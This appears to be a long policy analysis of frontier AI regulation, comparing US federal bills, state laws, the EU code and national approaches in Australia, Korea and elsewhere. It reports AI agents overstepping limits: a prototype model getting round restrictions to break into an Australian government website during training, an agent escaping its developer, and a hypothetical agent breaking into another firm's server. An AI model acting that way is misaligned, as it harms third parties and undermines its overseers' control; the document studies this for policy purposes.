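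The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but lets the Commerce Secretary act before any court does. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30 days. The Secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day final order, which a court could set aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

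The best argument for letting an official decide is speed, because someone could copy or misuse a dangerous model within hours, before a judge had understood the technical evidence. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline without explaining its security concern, which is the best argument for a judge. The think tank LawAI concluded that this had created a de facto licensing regime and that Congress urgently needed to replace it with legislation. Anthropic's June framework contains a sensible compromise, under which the agency could act immediately in an emergency but the measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

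Both bills would also stop other parts of the government from acting alone to halt models. In the FRONTIER Act, however, this limit applies only to actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as ordinary export control.

Imminent danger is a hard condition to meet. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused harm on the scale in Anthropic's draft. In June, Anthropic also suggested the option of blocking a developer's next models if it skipped its evaluations, which would let a regulator act before a crisis. The October draft reportedly no longer allows this. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

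Cantwell would have independent auditors check that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a model. This could catch problems earlier than either bill would, but it could also delay harmless models if auditors were scarce.

### How should the rules change over time?

Congress could write the detailed requirements itself or leave them to an agency, which can respond faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years, after inviting public comment on any change. Cantwell would give the job of writing standards to NIST. But a new administration can weaken an agency's rules without a vote in Congress. Congress could limit this by putting a few minimum duties in the statute and letting the agency add to them.

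Voluntary commitments can still be useful after a law passes, because companies can try measures that legislators aren't ready to require. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's latest proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Critics such as Democratic congressman Greg Casar think this falls far short. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

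### What should happen to state laws?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, for example, and set conditions on the AI they buy. The ban would cover any company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties replacing state laws would apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. If a smaller developer trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, neither California nor the federal government could require a safety framework for it under these rules.

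The bill's timing was also lopsided, because it set no delay for federal preemption but would have given large developers a year to publish frameworks. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticises OpenAI's federal proposal for specifying preemption in far more detail than thresholds or assessors.

The technology industry wants one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)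 explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on frontier laws, because the three states' requirements for frameworks are nearly the same.

Opponents of preemption think states need to be able to respond to new risks. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without broadly eliminating state laws.

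Opinion has moved towards Butler's side. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would allow stricter state laws, but she has not released the full text. On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, so he will have to show that the company's position has changed.

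### Are large companies writing rules that only they can afford?

Critics who say that codifying the White House accord would mostly burden smaller competitors are alleging regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. AI Central says the burden would also fall on independent researchers and developers who publish their model weights, because they lack the safety teams and board committees that the signatories already have. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also called the companies' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it.

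The usual reply is that the laws exempt small firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The cost also looks bearable for companies just inside the law. A developer at the bottom of the bill's "large" tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. If compliance cost it a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1.5% of its spending. The same $5 million would be only 0.15% for a company at the bottom of the "very large" tier, so the burden is uneven, but it's unlikely to keep a serious competitor out.

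Even if small firms are exempt, large ones can still influence what the rules require. A law that copies what the leading companies already do requires little new work from them and may not make their models much safer. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Its October draft gave the government less power than the FRONTIER Act would. But its proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would probably cover more of its own models than the state laws do, which would be surprising if it were trying to escape regulation. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to have outsiders set the standards, but not to go without a law.

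### Where the bills stand after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds (290 and 67) needed to override a presidential veto. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so a frontier AI law would need at least four Republicans.

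The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Its chances may have improved, because members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Cantwell may become chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her more influence over the Senate's version.

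Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states could move faster than Congress. In Utah, Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

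## Why do countries choose different mixes of commitments and law?

Governments outside the United States and the EU are dealing with the same companies and largely the same promises, but have handled them very differently. *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank paper (Appaya and Ng, 2024), sorts the available tools into four kinds: industry self-governance, soft law (non-binding principles and technical standards), hard law, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. It advises governments to choose based on how developed the country's AI industry is, what its laws already cover and what it has the resources to enforce.

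Australia is a good test of that advice because it changed its position twice in just over two years, while its industry and laws stayed much the same.

### Australia's two reversals

In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and, on the same day, a proposal to make similar rules compulsory, so that companies could practise before facing a law. The minister responsible, Ed Husic, said the standard would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024).

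The Australian government already doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) reports that an earlier consultation found broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies could not prevent harm. It proposed ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability for anyone who developed or deployed AI in high-risk settings. The government offered three ways to put them into law: add them to the existing rules for each sector, pass a framework law and amend other laws to fit, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy.

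The consultation lasted four weeks and drew more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Husic left the post in May 2025. In an interview the department published that November, the interviewer reminded his successor, Tim Ayres, that in January Husic had described the mandatory rules as being in their final stages. Ayres replied that he was building on Husic's work, then talked about a new AI Safety Institute.

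The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, called in August 2025 for a pause on developing the guardrails, as Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan* notes. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the commission wanted regulation only as a last resort, so that Australia would not fall behind economically.

In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the Australian government decided that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, with each regulator responsible for its own field (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). The University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* described this as a major reversal, but one that made sense because, according to the article, the plan's main goal was to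 attract international investment in data centres.

The decision to drop the guardrails seems to reflect a new minister's priorities more than the forestalling in the economists' models. The government justified it by pointing to existing laws and the need for flexibility, and did not argue that businesses had adopted the voluntary standard and so made a law unnecessary. Still, the standard may have made the guardrails easier to drop, because it gave businesses some guidance to follow in the meantime.

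The Australian Government (2026) held to this position in April 2026, when it replied to a Senate inquiry that had reported sixteen months earlier and wrote that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". It gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise existing regulators.

### The breach and the six duties

The second reversal began with data centres. On 15 July 2026 the government announced Australian Standards for AI, which it expected to legislate in early 2027. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. The release also promised strong copyright protection. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described the announcement as a move from voluntary standards to a mandatory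 national framework.

However, ministers still relied mostly on general law for the safety of the models themselves. The plans the Attorney-General's Department listed that month included a digital duty of care, privacy reform and changes to consumer law. None was specific to frontier developers.

In June, a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during training. It was looking for health statistics and got round restrictions to reach a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the information the model reached was not sensitive personal data.

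A parliamentary committee on AI, backed by both main parties, had been working since August. On 12 October it wrote to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, citing the breach as a reason to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

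On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the six things that a frontier AI company would have to do in order to operate in Australia:

1. Keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from its models.
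3. Allow independent evaluation of its models.
4. Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
5. Maintain and publish a safety and security framework.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Most of these duties resemble existing voluntary commitments. The second and fifth repeat what companies promised in Seoul, and the first extends the White House commitment on protecting model weights. The third is stricter than its Seoul counterpart, which let companies report that no outsiders took part in their assessments. OpenAI's three months of silence did most to justify the fourth. The sixth has no real equivalent among the voluntary commitments, because it would commit companies in advance to rules nobody has written yet.

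A new regulator would enforce these duties, with what the government calls "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would do the testing. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes one of them, a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The offence could cover a developer that never meant its agent to break in, whereas US hacking law may not. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

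The November plan did not revive the proposal that the government had dropped a year earlier.

| | Proposal of September 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, perhaps including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Content | Ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability | Six duties on security, risk, evaluation, reporting, published frameworks and later rules |
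| Legal form | Three options, from amending sector laws to a general AI act | Part of the Australian AI Standards legislation |
| Status in December 2026 | Set aside | Bills in preparation |

The 2024 proposal would have placed new duties on a bank or hospital that uses AI to make important decisions about people, but the November plan would leave it subject only to general law and its sector's rules, as it is now. The government changed its position on the companies that build the most powerful models but kept its earlier position on nearly everyone else.

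Much of the plan is still undecided. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft bill, a start date, a penalty level or a definition of a frontier AI company. It adds that the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, favours evaluators with "employee-like access" and suggests that laboratories training offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

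The committee also wants to stop regulators from using companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise them, while leaving regulators free to investigate independently. This is because a company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to describe the incident vaguely or report it late. The drawback is that a company could report early and hope investigators never find separate evidence. The government has accepted a recommendation to explore this kind of protection but left it out of its November announcement.

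Australia would probably have passed some kind of AI law without the breach, because the government had already promised legislation in July and Parliament had set up its committee in August. But the standards planned in July concerned electricity, water and copyright. The duties on model safety came only after the government learned what had happened to its own website. Albanese said the direct effects had been minor, which suggests that the late notice and the fear of a worse incident mattered more than the damage.

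### Korea passed its law first

South Korea went in the opposite order. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The act took effect in January 2026, before Australia's second reversal began.

Article 32 of the act requires a company to identify, assess and reduce safety risks while it develops and operates an AI system. The company must also set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These duties apply only if the system meets three conditions: it was trained using at least 10^26 operations, it uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and there is concern that it could have wide and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*).

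Four imaginary systems show how much the word "together" leaves out.

| System | Training operations | State-of-the-art technology? | Risk of wide and serious harm? | Does the safety duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new flagship model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new flagship model that seems harmless | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| A dangerous model built with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
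| An ageing model that newer ones have overtaken | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | No |

The second row shows a circular problem. The legal duty to assess a model depends partly on whether there is already reason to think it dangerous, but companies usually find out whether it is dangerous by assessing it. A developer could try to avoid the duty by saying it had seen no sign of serious risk, and that claim would be hard to refute without testing the model. A government could solve this by presuming that any very large new model is risky until its developer shows otherwise, much as the EU presumes systemic risk above its own threshold.

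The situation in the third row may be common. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Article 32 would not cover them. Anthropic's Seoul commitments have no compute threshold, so they cover its frontier models. In Korea the voluntary commitments therefore cover more models than the law does, though nobody can enforce them. A Korean signatory such as Naver or Samsung Electronics would be in the same position if it built a strong model below the threshold.

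The act's first year has been mostly a period of guidance. In a speech reported by 심 (2026), Frederico Costa, who leads AI and data policy for Amazon Web Services in the Asia-Pacific region and Japan, praised Korea for using the year to give practical direction before enforcement. He said duties work best when standards and guidance already exist. He cited research which found that European companies spend about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance, and that those unsure of their duties tend to cut planned AI investment by about 20%.

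Amazon has an interest in gentle enforcement, so its approval of the law's first year doesn't necessarily show that the law protects anyone. But Costa has a good point about order, and the comparison with Australia supports it. Korea gave companies time to practise after passing its law, so enforcement would follow unless legislators acted to prevent it. Australia gave companies that time before legislating, so ministers could abandon the law by not introducing it. The EU also left a year between imposing duties on general-purpose models and enforcing them.

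During the first-year grace period, a Korean company that ignored its legal duty was in much the same position as one that broke a voluntary promise, so a grace period like this is useful only if companies believe it will end.

### Korea's voluntary principles

In August 2026 the Korean government added a set of AI ethics principles, after consultations that began the previous December. The set contains three values (human dignity, the common good of society and sustainability) and seven principles, including safety, accountability and transparency. It carries no penalties, and the government says it does not replace legislation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily (2026).

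Companies objected anyway, mainly to a passage that encourages them to disclose where copyrighted training material came from and how they used it. A team leader at one AI company said it could influence the AI rules being discussed in Korea. Another person in the industry said training data was part of a company's competitive edge.

These companies feared that a voluntary text would make a law more likely rather than forestall one. The government had written this text, and companies tried to keep items out of it because they expected legislators to borrow from it later, as California's legislators did from companies' own safety frameworks. When companies write the voluntary text themselves, they can leave out whatever they would not want in a law.

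### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has a strong testing body but no legislation supporting it. A 2023 government white paper left AI to the existing sector regulators, on the grounds that new legislation could hold back innovation. The government elected in 2024 announced plans for an AI bill, according to the Australian proposals paper of September 2024. More than two years later, a House of Commons committee was still calling for one.

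The committee's November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, found ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has no legal right to see a model. Its work depends on companies' cooperation and on its ability to recruit experts, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

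The MPs want a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and block a release. Keeping it separate from the institute makes sense. Companies now let the institute's staff see unreleased models partly because those staff can't fine them. If the institute became the enforcer, companies might share only what the law required. But a regulator without its own experts would depend on the institute to tell it when to act, and companies would soon realise that whatever they showed the institute could reach the regulator.

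### Japan, China, India and Singapore

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. It lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice. The government's stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government has put more effort into international commitments, and as chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the group's voluntary code of conduct for developers.

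China has had binding rules for longer than any of the others, but most of them deal with a different problem. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules' stated purposes are the healthy development of the technology and the protection of national security and the public interest. They do not apply to models that are not offered to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during training, as OpenAI's did. Voluntary commitments do more to cover such cases. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and three had joined the Seoul commitments by early 2025.

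India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, which Hill (2025) describes as a way to encourage responsible adoption. The guidelines rely on existing law, such as the country's information technology and data protection acts, and on voluntary measures by industry. One guiding principle was to favour innovation over restraint. The government thought India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, but it left room to legislate if new risks appeared.

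Singapore has relied on detailed voluntary guidance and testing tools. It published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and another in January 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also has binding laws against particular harms, including a ban on deepfakes of election candidates. Officials have said they want to understand how the technology develops before writing general rules.

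### Do national conditions explain the differences?

The table lists two facts about each of the seven countries that might explain their choices. The Seoul signatories roughly indicate which countries have their own developers.

| Country | Seoul signatories based there | Binding safety duties on developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | None | Announced in November 2026 but not yet law |
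| South Korea | Samsung Electronics, Naver | Yes, where all three conditions hold |
| United Kingdom | None, though Google DeepMind has its head office in London | None |
| Japan | None | Expected to cooperate, with no penalties |
| China | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | Yes for services offered to the public, with an emphasis on content |
| India | None | None in the 2025 guidelines |
| Singapore | None | None in its voluntary frameworks |

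**Frontier developers.** A country that hosts a frontier developer can enforce a law more easily because it can inspect the company's offices and prosecute its managers. But it also has more to lose if the company moves away. Given these opposing effects, the mixed record isn't surprising. China and South Korea have developers and binding rules. The United Kingdom has a major laboratory but no binding rules, and Australia is preparing binding rules without having such a laboratory.

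Australia has a different kind of leverage over the companies, because it offers renewable energy and empty land for data centres. OpenAI is involved in building a very large one near Sydney. The parliamentary committee wanted to make early access to models a condition of training them in Australia. A country can therefore bargain with something developers need, even if none of them is based there. This works only while companies want to build there enough to accept the conditions.

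**Market size.** A developer can threaten to leave a small market. Suppose a national law costs a developer $5 million a year to follow. If its annual sales in the country are $1 billion, the law costs 0.5% of sales, and the developer will probably stay. If its sales are $20 million, the law costs 25% of sales, and the developer may well leave.

Complying costs less if the law requires things that the developer already does elsewhere. If the small country accepts the framework and audit that the developer prepared for Illinois or the EU, the extra cost might be only $200,000, or 1% of sales. A small market therefore limits how unusual a country's rules can be more than it limits whether the country can have rules at all. Australia's six duties are consistent with this, because each resembles something that companies already do or that another jurisdiction already requires. Market size doesn't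 explain why India and Japan chose voluntary measures, since companies would be very reluctant to abandon either market.

**The regulator's expertise.** The countries with the most expertise do not always legislate first. The United Kingdom has one of the best-known testing institutes in the world but has not legislated, while Australia announced its duties in the year its own institute opened. Appaya and Ng warn that hard law takes a lot of resources to implement, and the Australian institute's budget is about A$7.5 million a year. If each specialist cost A$300,000 a year in salary and equipment, the whole budget would pay for 25 people, who would have to test models from every frontier company operating in the country. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people" in response to the government's plan.

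Australia can draw on some of the United Kingdom's expertise. The two countries have an agreement to share information on testing methods and do joint research, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Expertise seems to affect how well a law works more than whether a country passes one, which is a reason to worry about countries that legislate before they have hired experts.

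**Existing sector laws.** Nearly every government that has chosen voluntary measures says its existing laws cover most harms. This argument is good for AI in medical devices or lending, where a regulator already knows the field, but much weaker for training frontier models. The Australian proposals paper said in 2024 that the country had few rules on how companies develop AI, unlike for gene or nuclear technology.

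Existing laws also do not explain the timing. Australia's privacy, consumer and criminal laws were much the same in December 2025, when ministers called them the right foundation, and in November 2026, when ministers announced six new duties. Existing laws do help explain why the new duties are so narrow, because ministers could still leave everyday uses of AI to other regulators.

**Legal tradition.** South Korea and Japan, the two civil-law countries that passed general AI acts, are used to framework statutes that set out aims and leave the details to ministries. In common-law countries such as the United Kingdom, India, Singapore and Australia, judges can extend older rules on negligence to new products, so governments can more easily argue that a new act is unnecessary. This pattern fits six of the seven countries until late 2025. China is a separate case because its Communist Party directs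 both legislation and enforcement.

The pattern has since weakened. Australia is preparing a statute, and the three American states that regulate frontier developers are all common-law jurisdictions. Legal tradition is also a poor predictor of how strict a law will be. Japan and South Korea passed framework acts within about five months of each other, but only South Korea's act sets a safety duty for the largest models that the government can enforce.

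**Recent incidents.** An incident is the best explanation for Australia's second reversal, just as the Austin Dam collapse explains Pennsylvania's dam law. But incidents don't explain which countries legislated first. South Korea and the EU legislated before any AI agent was publicly known to have escaped its developer. The United States had the most serious incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, and the federal government responded with a voluntary accord.

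One difference may be whom the incident embarrassed. The Australian breach hit a government website, and the developer told the government three months late. Ministers had to explain both facts to voters and could blame a foreign company for them. In Washington, the companies involved were American, and the President was also worried about staying ahead of China. An incident gives a government a reason to act quickly, but the government will usually use whatever instrument it was already preparing. The Australian government had already promised an AI bill in July, so it could add the new duties to it.

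**The wish to attract investment** appears in almost every government's explanation, but it is the least useful condition for predicting what a government will do. Japan and India gave it as a reason to avoid strict rules, and the Melbourne academics gave it as the reason Australia dropped its guardrails. But in 2024 the Australian government had argued that compatible regulation would attract foreign investment and that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI. In November 2026 Albanese returned to that argument and said that "social licence" (public acceptance) was "absolutely critical".

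Both arguments can be true. Companies prefer to build where the rules are light, and the public is less willing to accept data centres and AI services when it thinks nobody is overseeing them. Which argument ministers follow seems to depend on what they fear more at the time. In 2025 an economic adviser was warning Australian ministers about falling behind. A year later they were facing local opposition to data centres and had just learned that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

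## Where do the rules of different countries already agree, and where do they differ?

Governments that disagree about whether to legislate often ask much the same things of frontier developers. They differ more over which models and which dangers their rules should cover. CSIS compared nine texts as of June 2026. Six are American state laws and bills: California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

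### The shared core

In all nine texts, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. Every text except Anthropic's also includes measures to protect models from theft, and every text except the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers.

The rules agree only loosely on publication. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must post its framework on its website and describe the reasons for any redactions. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. In South Korea, which CSIS did not include, Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires companies to submit their results to a minister.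 A researcher in Paris or Seoul may therefore learn more about a developer's safety plans from the disclosures California requires than from those required locally.

The EU chapter is more demanding about what goes into the framework. Signatories have to justify their criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached so far. Before release, a signatory decides whether the new model's risks are acceptable, and if they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Of these rules, this comes closest to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that a company can't make safe enough, although the company still writes its own criteria.

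### Why the texts resemble each other

The "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments adopt EU rules because the EU market is so large, may explain why some countries' rules agree. CSIS doubts this. The first influential text on frontier AI was President Biden's 2023 executive order, and most of the US state bills took their compute threshold from it.

CSIS argues that the rules developed together between late 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed it, began chairing one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the group on the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the expert report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups commented on nearly all the texts. CSIS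 notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

The nine texts' agreement on the four measures is weaker evidence that these are the right ones than it would be if nine groups had arrived at them separately. The American texts borrowed from each other, and CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with the bills in New York and Massachusetts moving rapidly towards California's modest version once it had passed. Anthropic published its framework to influence the same debates.

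CSIS itself warns that the most widely accepted measures are "the minimum common denominator" that interested parties would accept. It cites SaferAI's ratings of companies with published safety frameworks, in which the best scored only 34% for risk management. A company could probably adopt all four measures and still score that badly, because none of them sets a required level of safety. CSIS adds that binding duties alone would not be enough either, since skilled attackers can often bypass developers' current safeguards.

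A shared minimum is still useful. Researchers at Oxford found that companies' published frameworks closely matched the measures in the EU's safety chapter, so a developer that moves into a new market can add to its existing framework instead of starting again.

### Four differences in scope

CSIS found that the texts differ in who has duties, which models they cover, which risks they address and how they define a catastrophe.

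SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill place duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would have reached further along the supply chain. The EU places light duties on companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. Illinois sets requirements for the outside auditors that developers hire, and CSIS worries that the threat of penalties could deter independent researchers from auditing. That worry seems misplaced for the final Illinois text, which penalises large developers, not auditors, for failed audits.

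The laws' different compute thresholds have a large effect on how many models they cover. The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate models below that threshold. In May 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU's safety duties would have covered roughly eighteen models, and California's would have covered three.

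The EU's lower threshold may eventually cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, taking international standards into account. The two thresholds could therefore move closer together, though neither government has to change its own.

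All the American texts address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. The EU adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Current US state laws define a catastrophe by SB 53's figures for casualties and damage. CSIS contrasts this with a broader European approach that includes damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment. The comparison is slightly unfair, because CSIS takes much of the European list from the incidents that companies must report afterwards, while the American figures cover dangers that companies must plan for. Comparing the two sets of reporting rules is fairer and shows an even wider gap.

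### The duties side by side

The entries below for California and New York follow each state's statute, SB 53 in California and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in New York, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European deadlines come from the code's safety chapter, so they describe what signatories do.

| | California | New York | EU | South Korea | Seoul commitments |
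|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations. Main duties apply if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25. The AI Office can add others | At least 10^26, state-of-the-art, and a concern about wide and serious harm | The most capable models, with no compute figure |
| Risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California | Systemic risks, including manipulation | Wide and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | Severe risks that the company identifies |
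| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Yes, with exceptions | Not part of Article 32 | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None in Article 32 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |

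Illinois uses the same definitions as California and New York. CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

Several entries describe rules with exceptions or limited penalties. An EU signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. A Korean company can be fined for breaching its safety duty only after it ignores an order to stop or correct the breach. In California, Illinois and New York, even developers with revenue below $500 million must report serious incidents involving a frontier model, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to larger companies.

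### Two models from one company

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue sells two models around the world. It trained the smaller one with 4 × 10^25 operations and the larger one with 2 × 10^26. Both are among the most capable models available, because the company trained the smaller one more efficiently. The company has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code. It is March 2027, and the New York and Illinois laws are in force.

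| Rules | Smaller model (4 × 10^25) | Larger model (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Covered |
| EU safety duties | Covered | Covered |
| South Korea's Article 32 | Not covered | Covered if people have reason to fear wide and serious harm |
| Seoul commitments | Covered | Covered |

The smaller model was trained with four times the EU's compute threshold and less than half of the American one. In the EU, it falls under the safety duties and the company must notify the Commission about it, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. In the three states, the larger model makes the company a large frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only models above 10^26, so it could leave the smaller one out. If the company had trained only the smaller model, it would have no duties under the three state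 laws, despite its $2 billion in revenue.

Revenue matters under the state laws but much less for the EU's safety duties. If the company had $400 million in revenue, state law would not require it to write a framework for its larger model. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model, covering things like the model's intended uses.

### A break-in that injures nobody

On 1 March 2027 the company discovers that an agent running on its larger model has broken into another firm's server and copied some files. Nobody has been hurt and the damage is small.

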